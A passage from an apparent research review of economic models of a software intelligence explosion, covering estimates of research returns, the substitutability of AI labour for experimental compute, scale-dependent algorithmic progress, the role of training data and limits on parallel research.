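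Tadepalli puts the efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold, by dividing the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency figure is an average that gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, one of which counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. Using the running cost alone would give returns of 1.36, while using only the gains that don't depend on size would give about 0.1.

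He then drew all six inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Draws above one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough in 49 per cent of draws. Only capability does in 37 per cent, only efficiency does in 7 per cent, and neither does in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

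Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which is true in 80 per cent of draws. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether overall progress accelerates, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Overall progress never accelerates in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but does so in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. He concludes that a regulator who wants to prevent an explosion should concentrate on slowing efficiency progress. With his central values, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough to prevent one.

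Efficiency accounts for so much of the uncertainty partly because the model's assumptions about capability are generous. Although nobody has estimated σ, learning its value would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty, because σ affects only the capability returns, which usually exceed one anyway. But σ largely determines how much research a laboratory can do while people still do some of the tasks. Predicting how much progress speeds up over five years, rather than whether it keeps accelerating indefinitely, would therefore require a good estimate of σ.

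### How well do task lengths predict automation?

The Pareto exponent, k, is estimated from 15 tasks, the only ones longer than four hours that METR has timed a person completing successfully. The estimate rises with the minimum task length used in the fit, from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. If long tasks followed a Pareto distribution, the choice of minimum would make little difference.

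METR may have few long tasks because they are expensive to time. Some of its tasks have an eight-hour limit, and only five of the 31 tasks it estimates at eight hours or more have a measured length. The longest measured task takes 18.5 hours, so the data contain nothing like a research project that takes months. Leaving such projects out makes k too high, which in turn makes the capability returns too high. Long tasks may instead be rarer than a Pareto distribution predicts, which would favour acceleration.

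The conclusion that capability improves fast enough holds under either of two pessimistic assumptions, but not under both together. Setting k to 0.52 or σ to zero lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Doing both lowers them to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

Ordering tasks by length alone is harder to defend. Deciding which of two proposals to pursue presumably takes an experienced researcher a few hours at most, and current models complete much longer programming tasks. Yet on TASTE most of them barely did better than guessing. If length were a good measure of difficulty, models that can do a day's programming should also be able to judge proposals well. METR's tasks also have a clear scope, are scored automatically and require little outside context, unlike a great deal of research. Longer horizons on such tasks may be weak evidence that models are improving at the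 parts of research that depend on judgement.

Suppose 5 per cent of the work is judgements that AI never learns to make, however long its time horizon. The capability condition then fails, and acceleration eventually stops. With σ = 0.61, it stops only as research effort approaches about 2,200 times what the human staff could do alone. With σ = 0, the limit is 20 times. A permanent human bottleneck could therefore allow an enormous burst of progress or prevent one, and the available evidence on σ isn't enough to tell which.

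### Quality within a single task

Dividing research into tasks only partly removes the assumption that numbers can replace ability. Within each task, Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable. A system that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a much lower cost, so he classes better work on an automated task as a gain in efficiency. He admits that his objection to the standard model still applies, but finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

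Whether more copies can replace better researchers depends on how easily someone can check the results. A thousand mediocre attempts to make a program run faster may be as good as one excellent attempt, because the laboratory can time them all and keep the best. Proposals for next year's research programme are harder to judge, so a thousand mediocre ones are of little use without somebody who can recognise the good one.

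The same assumption means that the model leaves out superhuman research taste. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a cheaper way of doing that task, whereas in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* such systems drive the fastest scenarios. Tadepalli lists this as a limitation, and it may make his results understate acceleration, while leaving out compute for experiments may make them overstate it. The two omissions are related, because better taste is most valuable when compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run.

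## Compute for experiments as a second input to research

In both Jones's equation and Tadepalli's model, labour alone can produce research. But machine learning researchers can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will work, because no theory predicts how a change to a network's design or training data will affect what a large model learns. They have to test the change in training runs. A small gain is hard to tell from luck, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they often repeat the test several times and at several model sizes.

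Some ideas take little compute to test. Researchers can check whether a new program does the same calculations faster by timing it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. But suppose that most ideas need a training run, and that a laboratory has enough chips for 100 runs a month. If its 50 researchers have two ideas each month, it can test them all. With 5,000 researchers, it has 10,000 ideas but can still test only 100. The extra researchers can help pick the best 100 ideas and design the tests more carefully, but this probably wouldn't increase progress a hundredfold.

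### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for its users. The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

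Epoch AI calculated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI released in the period, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for three to five and a half months. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

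| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its training cost is a rough estimate for one video model. Some of the remaining money paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments. These shares of spending also overstate experiments' share of calculations, because chips sit idle more often between small experiments than during one long run.

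More recent figures are less detailed. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts R&D at roughly half of all the compute the company used that year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, so this figure combines the compute that runs AI researchers with the compute that tests their ideas, and Anthropic does not publish the split.

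Companies clearly value experiments at today's ratio of labour to chips. In a software intelligence explosion, that ratio would rise enormously, because AI labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same.

### A formula with two inputs

Let L be research labour and E experimental compute, each expressed as a multiple of its present amount. Most writers on this question, including Whitfill and Wu, combine the two like this:

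R = [ w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × E^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, and w is the weight of labour. If w is 0.5, 1 per cent more labour at present adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ is the same for all amounts of L and E. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = L^w × E^(1−w).

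R now takes the place of L in Jones's equation, so the proportional growth rate of efficiency is:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, E stays at 1 while AI labour grows in proportion to A. The long-run outcome depends on σ.

| σ | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | Eventually rises in proportion to labour | r above 1 |
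| 1 | Rises as L^w | w × r above 1 |
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | β below zero |

When σ is above one, enough labour can replace experiments altogether, and the familiar condition applies, but only once labour is abundant. At the start, 1 per cent more labour still adds only w per cent to effort, so progress can slow before it speeds up.

When σ is exactly one, a 1 per cent increase in labour always adds w per cent to research input, however much labour there is. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which makes r 1.5. If labour were the only input, each doubling of efficiency would take 13 per cent less time than the last. With w = 0.5, the product w × r is 0.75, and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Progress slows despite the high returns to research because the stock of chips is fixed and only labour, which has half the weight in research input, is growing.

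So r must exceed 1/w, which is two if labour's weight is a half and three if it is a third, the weight that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget. Of the central estimates of r in the earlier table, only those for SAT solvers and for algorithms in general are above three, and neither comes from AI. The Chinese companies' accounts suggest a higher threshold. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million respectively in the first half. If all the staff count as researchers and all the R&D compute as experiments, labour's share is 25 to 28 per cent, and r would have to be at least 3.5.

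When σ is below one, r no longer matters. Research effort stops growing once labour is abundant, and for any β above zero ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must eventually slow. If β were below zero, ideas would get easier to find as technology advances, and a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI labour. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

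### How high is the ceiling?

With σ below one, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, just as the AI term does in Tadepalli's formula. If the weights are equal and compute is fixed, this leaves:

R = 0.5^(σ/(σ−1)) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited labour can at most double research effort. At σ = 0.71 the exponent is 2.5, and research effort can rise at most about 6-fold. At σ = 0.83 the exponent is 5, and the limit is 32-fold. If λ is 1, the same limits apply to the speed of research. If λ is 0.6, the limits on speed fall to about 1.5, 3 and 8 times.

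Davidson chose equal weights because laboratories seem short of both inputs. They pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers ask for more chips. But the ceiling is sensitive to this choice. If labour's weight is a third, the ceiling drops to 1.5 at σ = 0.5, 2.8 at σ = 0.71 and 7.6 at σ = 0.83.

The next table gives research effort for finite amounts of labour, with equal weights.

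| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour gets only a third of the way to the ceiling. A tenfold increase gives fairly similar results in all five columns, so the early effects of AI labour on research would be weak evidence about which column is right.

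Self-sustaining acceleration also ends long before research effort gets near the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for fixed compute amounts to an r of 2.4 multiplied by a labour weight of 0.5, which gives 1.2. They keep that weight constant, which is the σ = 1 case. If σ is 0.83 instead, the weight shrinks as labour grows, and by the time AI labour has risen a little over fivefold, it is too small to offset rising difficulty. With λ = 1, the growth rate peaks only about 7 per cent above where it started. Most of the speed-up would have to come from the jump when a large AI workforce first takes over, not from the feedback loop that follows.

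### Borrowing σ from factories

The sceptics' figure of about 0.7 comes from studies of the wider economy. The best known is a 2014 study of American manufacturing by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who estimated how easily capital and labour replace each other and found a σ well below one. If research resembles manufacturing in this respect, with chips as the capital, a fixed stock of chips would limit the speed-up to roughly sixfold.

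Davidson doubts that the comparison between factories and AI research holds. A factory worker without a machine often can't make the product at all, but a researcher without enough chips can still think harder about which experiment to run. The estimates also come from real factories, where changes in machinery per worker are modest, and the argument extends them to increases in labour of a thousandfold or more.

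Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a more damaging objection based on the history of AI. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image recognition network of 2012, while the labour devoted to leading AI research has grown by three or four. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so if σ is low, labour should by now be the bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. At σ = 0.71, a ten-thousandfold rise in compute per researcher should have cut the ratio of compute spending to staff spending to about a fortieth of what it was, but companies spend more on compute than on staff.

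Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a σ above 0.83. But he thinks the argument is weaker if the scarce input is something other than raw compute.

### What the laboratories' own spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research directly. They collected figures on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

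Their method relies on relative prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible uses more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ determines how much more. If relative wages double, the company quadruples its compute per employee when σ is 2, but raises it by only about 40 per cent when σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. In the compute version, which assumes that researchers need a quantity of compute, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, which is how companies behave when a cheap input can replace an expensive one.

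In the experiments version, researchers need experiments close in size to a leading company's training runs. Those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as they would if nothing else could do the same job. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

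The contrast survives most of their checks.

| Data or method | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row's σ of 0.89 is below the threshold of one, unlike the others, so Whitfill and Wu are too generous in describing these results as qualitatively similar. However, the standard error of 0.10 means that the true value could be one or slightly more. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300.

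The weakest part of the data is research compute. Companies did not report it, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimates of σ don't change if the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, but they do if the true ratio has shifted over time. Assuming a constant ratio is a bigger problem for the experiments version, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. One of the two inputs then does not vary in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong.

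The method also assumes that companies pay market prices and adjust freely. But some of their compute comes through deals with investors such as Amazon, much of their staff's pay is in shares, and a fast-growing company may be limited by how quickly it can train new people.

Another problem is that the data show how companies behave when compute becomes abundant, since compute per employee rose enormously from 2014 to 2024. A software intelligence explosion would instead make labour abundant and compute scarce. The formula assumes that σ is the same in both directions, but it might not be, because more compute can always go into larger experiments, while extra researchers may run out of useful things to do.

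Whitfill and Wu leave the question open because the answer depends on which version is used, and neither is clearly right. The compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. Instead, it reversed the result. For this reason, they leaned towards the experiments version in an earlier draft, though without much confidence.

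### Do experiments have to be large?

In the version of the model that counts near-frontier experiments, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage. Each experiment uses a fixed fraction of the compute of a leading training run, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of them, however efficient its software becomes.

One of Davidson's replies is that AI researchers could learn from smaller experiments. If a laboratory can predict how an idea will perform at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a constant factor, which has no effect on the explosion condition. But the factor would grow if AI systems got better at such predictions as they improved. In the extreme case where the number of useful experiments rises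 in proportion to A, both inputs grow together, and progress accelerates whenever r is above one, whatever the value of σ. That could not go on forever, since some effects presumably never show up in tiny models.

Another reply is that better researchers get more from each experiment. They can choose more promising ideas, test several at once, or stop a run early once the result is clear. Davidson thinks people who apply a low σ to AI research underestimate how much better and faster experiments could get. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI researchers, and scores on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark suggest current models are not yet good at choosing between ideas.

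Davidson also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen, because leading training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it has not. A critic replied that the number may not have fallen at any one company. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. Davidson's impression is that companies have expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he isn't confident of it. Figures for one company's experiments over several years would settle the question, but no company has published them.

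Greenblatt imagines a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, faster and better thinking helps a great deal up to the present human level, and it would be a strange coincidence if the gains stopped just there. Davidson considers this the strongest argument against the experiments version. A defender can still reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers complain that they have too few. Companies buy chips to match the researchers they have, which would explain why the gains might shrink at about the present level.

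### Working with a tenth of the compute

Greenblatt has also tried to estimate the weights without using budgets. From his own guesses and some informal polling, he thinks researchers working on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted to having less. If σ is 1, compute's weight must be 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. That leaves 0.6 for labour, almost twice the weight that Ho and Whitfill give it. If the researchers would be three times slower, labour's weight is 0.52.

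He combines this with rough growth rates for language models. Each year, compute grows fourfold, labour grows 1.6-fold after adjusting for duplicated work, and algorithms improve three- to fourfold. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold, r is about 1.5 and w × r is 0.9, slightly too low for acceleration. If they improve fourfold, w × r is 0.99. Both results depend on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles AI labour. Greenblatt came to think that it probably quadruples AI labour, because the same efficiency gain also makes more capable systems possible. That would double w × r to 1.8 at the 3.5-fold rate, well above the threshold, so the conclusion again depends on how many extra copies a gain in ability is equivalent to.

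His estimate constrains σ less. A 2.5-fold slowdown with a tenth of the compute fits a σ of 1 with a compute weight of 0.4, which implies no ceiling on research effort. It fits a σ of 0.5 equally well if compute's weight is one-sixth, in which case unlimited labour could raise research effort only sixfold. Distinguishing these cases would require asking researchers how much faster they would work with ten or a hundred times as many equally good colleagues and the same number of chips.

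## Whether better algorithms depend on larger training runs and more data

A fixed stock of chips limits both the size of the largest training run and the number of experiments. Most models of the feedback loop assume that better algorithms can make up for the limit on training. In these models, capability depends only on algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T, a product researchers call effective compute. Doubling A is then worth as much as doubling T at any scale, so a laboratory could keep improving its models on the chips it already has.

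Researchers also rely on this assumption to measure algorithmic efficiency, A. They can't observe it directly, so they take the improvement in models over time, subtract what extra compute explains, and credit algorithms with the rest. But if some algorithms bring larger gains at higher levels of compute, part of that remainder comes from the growth in compute.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

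*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, starts from the finding that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tried to identify the inventions responsible.

They first took a small transformer, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Switching to an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.67. An older way of encoding word order raised it by a factor of 1.44, and an older activation function by 1.17. Undoing four improvements together raised it by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate measurements multiplied to 3.55. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying their individual effects overstates progress.

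They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, training both at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. For each design, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell towards a floor along a power law:

loss above the floor = k × T^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute T. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the later improvements had a similar exponent, 0.089, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

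The switch to Chinchilla scaling also matters more in large runs. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow as fast as the model, which is the rule now called Chinchilla scaling.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 arithmetic operations. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to the early transformer gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gives 2.6-fold, or about 3,360-fold in total. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 91 per cent, from an earlier version that extrapolated to 2025. At 10^16 operations, all the changes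 together might give only a 20-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

The totals are uncertain because the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude below the scale of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. But the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range tested, and this result needs no extrapolation.

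### How progress can stop when compute stops

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as compute increases, so the usual method would measure steady algorithmic progress even though no new algorithms were introduced after the switch.

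Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version. Instead of C = A × T, they suppose that capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while A is below T. Suppose T stays at 100, in arbitrary units.

| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
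| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Once A passes 100, capability stays at T², or 10,000. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency drops from one to zero, which breaks the feedback loop through capability however high r is. Doubling training compute to 200 would raise the limit to 40,000.

Researchers would not see this limit in past data, because they calculate A as C/T, which under this formula equals min(A, T). Suppose the available algorithms have long been good enough for much larger runs, so that A exceeds T, and training compute grows fourfold a year. C/T then also grows fourfold a year, which looks like rapid algorithmic progress but ends when compute stops growing.

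Real algorithms are less extreme than this. The transformer beat the LSTM at every scale in the experiments, so it would have been worth inventing even if compute had never grown. Progress would still have slowed to some degree.

### What this does to estimates of r

The estimates of r for language models come from years when training compute rose about fourfold annually. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the MIT figures to show how much this matters. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations, which is about half as many doublings.

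If research effort was the same in both cases, r falls in the same proportion. The next table shows Ho and Whitfill's two estimates after this correction and after the larger one implied by a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations.

| Progress counted | Share of measured doublings | r, effort measured by OpenAI's staff and compute | r, effort measured by papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 100% | 0.96 | 1.89 |
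| At 10^18 operations | 51% | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| At 10^16 operations | 37% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Both estimates end up below one, before any allowance for a shortage of experimental compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that the usual figure of threefold progress a year is too low and that tenfold is a better guess. Using the tenfold figure would roughly double r, almost exactly cancelling the correction for 10^18 operations. But that figure includes gains from better data and later stages of training, and nobody has measured how far those gains depend on scale. Overall, the article's author concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than they had previously thought, but still possible.

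### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Estimates of algorithmic progress should include improvements that work best in large runs, because these still help a laboratory that already has the chips for such runs. Tadepalli counted only improvements that help equally at every scale in the calculation that lowered his efficiency returns to about 0.1. With compute held constant at the 2023 scale, the MIT figures imply roughly a tenfold gain from the early transformer to the models of 2023 (3.7 × 2.6), or nearly 1.5-fold a year. That may be too low, because the 2.6 includes only a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each word. Forethought cites a later paper that puts this gain at sevenfold at 10^22 operations, which would raise the pace to about 1.8-fold a year.

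Some estimates of r already allow for scale. Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 3 to 1.7 by multiplying it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how many months algorithmic efficiency in image recognition takes to double. The nine-month estimate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) and the 16-month estimate from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). OpenAI held accuracy fixed, so the training runs it compared use less compute each year, and gains that appear only with more compute aren't counted. Multiplying r by 9/16 has nearly the same effect as the correction for 10^18 operations, and applying both would count the same problem twice.

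The same kind of check is possible for language models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later with a program called nanochat. The article attributes a factor of six in this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is equivalent to halving the cost about every 13 months. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithms with a much larger gain for the same model, 700-fold, but they measure performance by loss, while the nanochat comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning.

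The bias towards large scale may also result from what researchers were trying to do. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could search for those algorithms, as some academic laboratories do now. Economists call such a change of aim directed technical change. This reply is reasonable, but there is little evidence of how much those researchers would find. Epoch AI suspects that large gains at constant compute are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already.

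Progress would also depend on how thoroughly people had already searched for improvements at the present scale. Forethought pictures a separate pool of possible improvements for each scale, which researchers can explore only once they have enough compute. AI researchers would therefore have more left to find if an explosion began just after a large expansion in compute than if it began after years at the same scale. The size of the next pool is unknown, and past progress is a poor guide to it.

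### How much of the progress came from data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count better training data as a better algorithm. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data should be a separate term. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He considers their designs practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests developers use.

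Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run a version of the experiment that he, like Ho and Whitfill, proposed. They combined seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 operations, and compared how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold.

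The gains from newer models and newer data also overlap. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects of model and data explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But the newest model with the newest data improved on the 2019 combination by about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold.

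The result is consistent with the MIT study, which trained all its models on the same text and so could not detect gains from data. But the result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps at small scale but stops helping with enough compute.

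### Which data AI researchers could produce

If data is the main source of progress, a software intelligence explosion needs AI systems that can supply more data. Selecting better text from existing sources is probably the easiest part to automate. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with the point that AI researchers could train models on different selections and keep the one that works best. However, most of the collections in the experiment come from the same web crawl, and the gains from sorting it again are limited.

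AI systems can also write new training problems, at least where a program can check the answer, as with mathematical exercises, coding tasks with tests and simulated websites. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of data to be easier to expand than well-filtered text, and think that AI systems could help to design it. The feedback loop also needs this data most, since a faster program or a lower loss is easy to verify. Producing it still takes compute from the same fixed stock.

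Another source is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But somebody has to train the teacher first, and copying its output does not by itself raise the highest level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation explains most of the recent fall in the cost of running a model of given quality, which it puts at about threefold a year. If so, part of that fall depends on ever better teachers, and this could affect the number of AI researchers as well as their quality. With a fixed stock of chips, small models might catch up with the best large one and then stop improving, unless the large one improved for some other reason.

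Expert knowledge is harder to replace. Millidge says billions of dollars go to doctors, scientists and other specialists who write questions and worked answers for AI companies. He takes this as a sign that current systems still can't learn the way a general intelligence would. AI systems as good as these specialists could presumably write such material themselves, but in areas where no program can check the answers, they would need another way to tell good ones from bad. Otherwise they would train their successors on their own mistakes.

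Reasoning alone cannot produce facts that nobody has recorded, such as the result of a new chemistry experiment or how customers will respond to a product. In AI research, most of the missing facts are the results of training runs, so a shortage of data is largely a shortage of compute for experiments. In other fields, data could remain scarce for much longer. This difference could be one cause of the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which systems improve quickly at optimising algorithms and slowly at other work.

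### What tests at several scales could settle

Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, because researchers cannot separate the effect of algorithms from that of training compute using data from a period when compute was growing. A laboratory could train models with the best recipe from each year, using, for example, 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 operations, and compare the yearly gains across scales.

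If the gains were the same at all three scales, A and T would multiply, and the usual estimates of r would need no correction. If the gains were larger at 10^22 but continued year after year at every scale, progress could continue on fixed chips, and the rate at the largest scale would be the one to use for r. If the gains at each scale faded a few years after researchers first reached that scale, the extreme formula would be nearly correct. Repeating the runs with each year's data would show whether better text still helps large models.

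Such a test would need many runs, and a single run at 10^22 operations takes a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. The test also wouldn't show what researchers could achieve if they focused on improving models at a fixed scale, because the people who wrote the past recipes expected compute to keep growing. To find that out, a laboratory could give a team a constant training budget for several years and see how long its models kept improving.

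## Limits on parallel work and the time each round takes

Doubling the number of researchers on a problem rarely halves the time needed to solve it. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a λ below one.

### Why λ is below one

Some of the loss comes from duplicated work. A company that doubles its factories and workers can make at least twice as many cars, because the new factories can do exactly what the old ones do. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output. If two teams separately find the same algorithm, they have produced only one algorithm.

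Researchers can avoid duplicating work by telling one another what they are working on, but that takes time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites Brooks's law, under which the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form almost 500,000. Large organisations avoid most of those conversations by dividing people into departments, but some departments then repeat each other's work.

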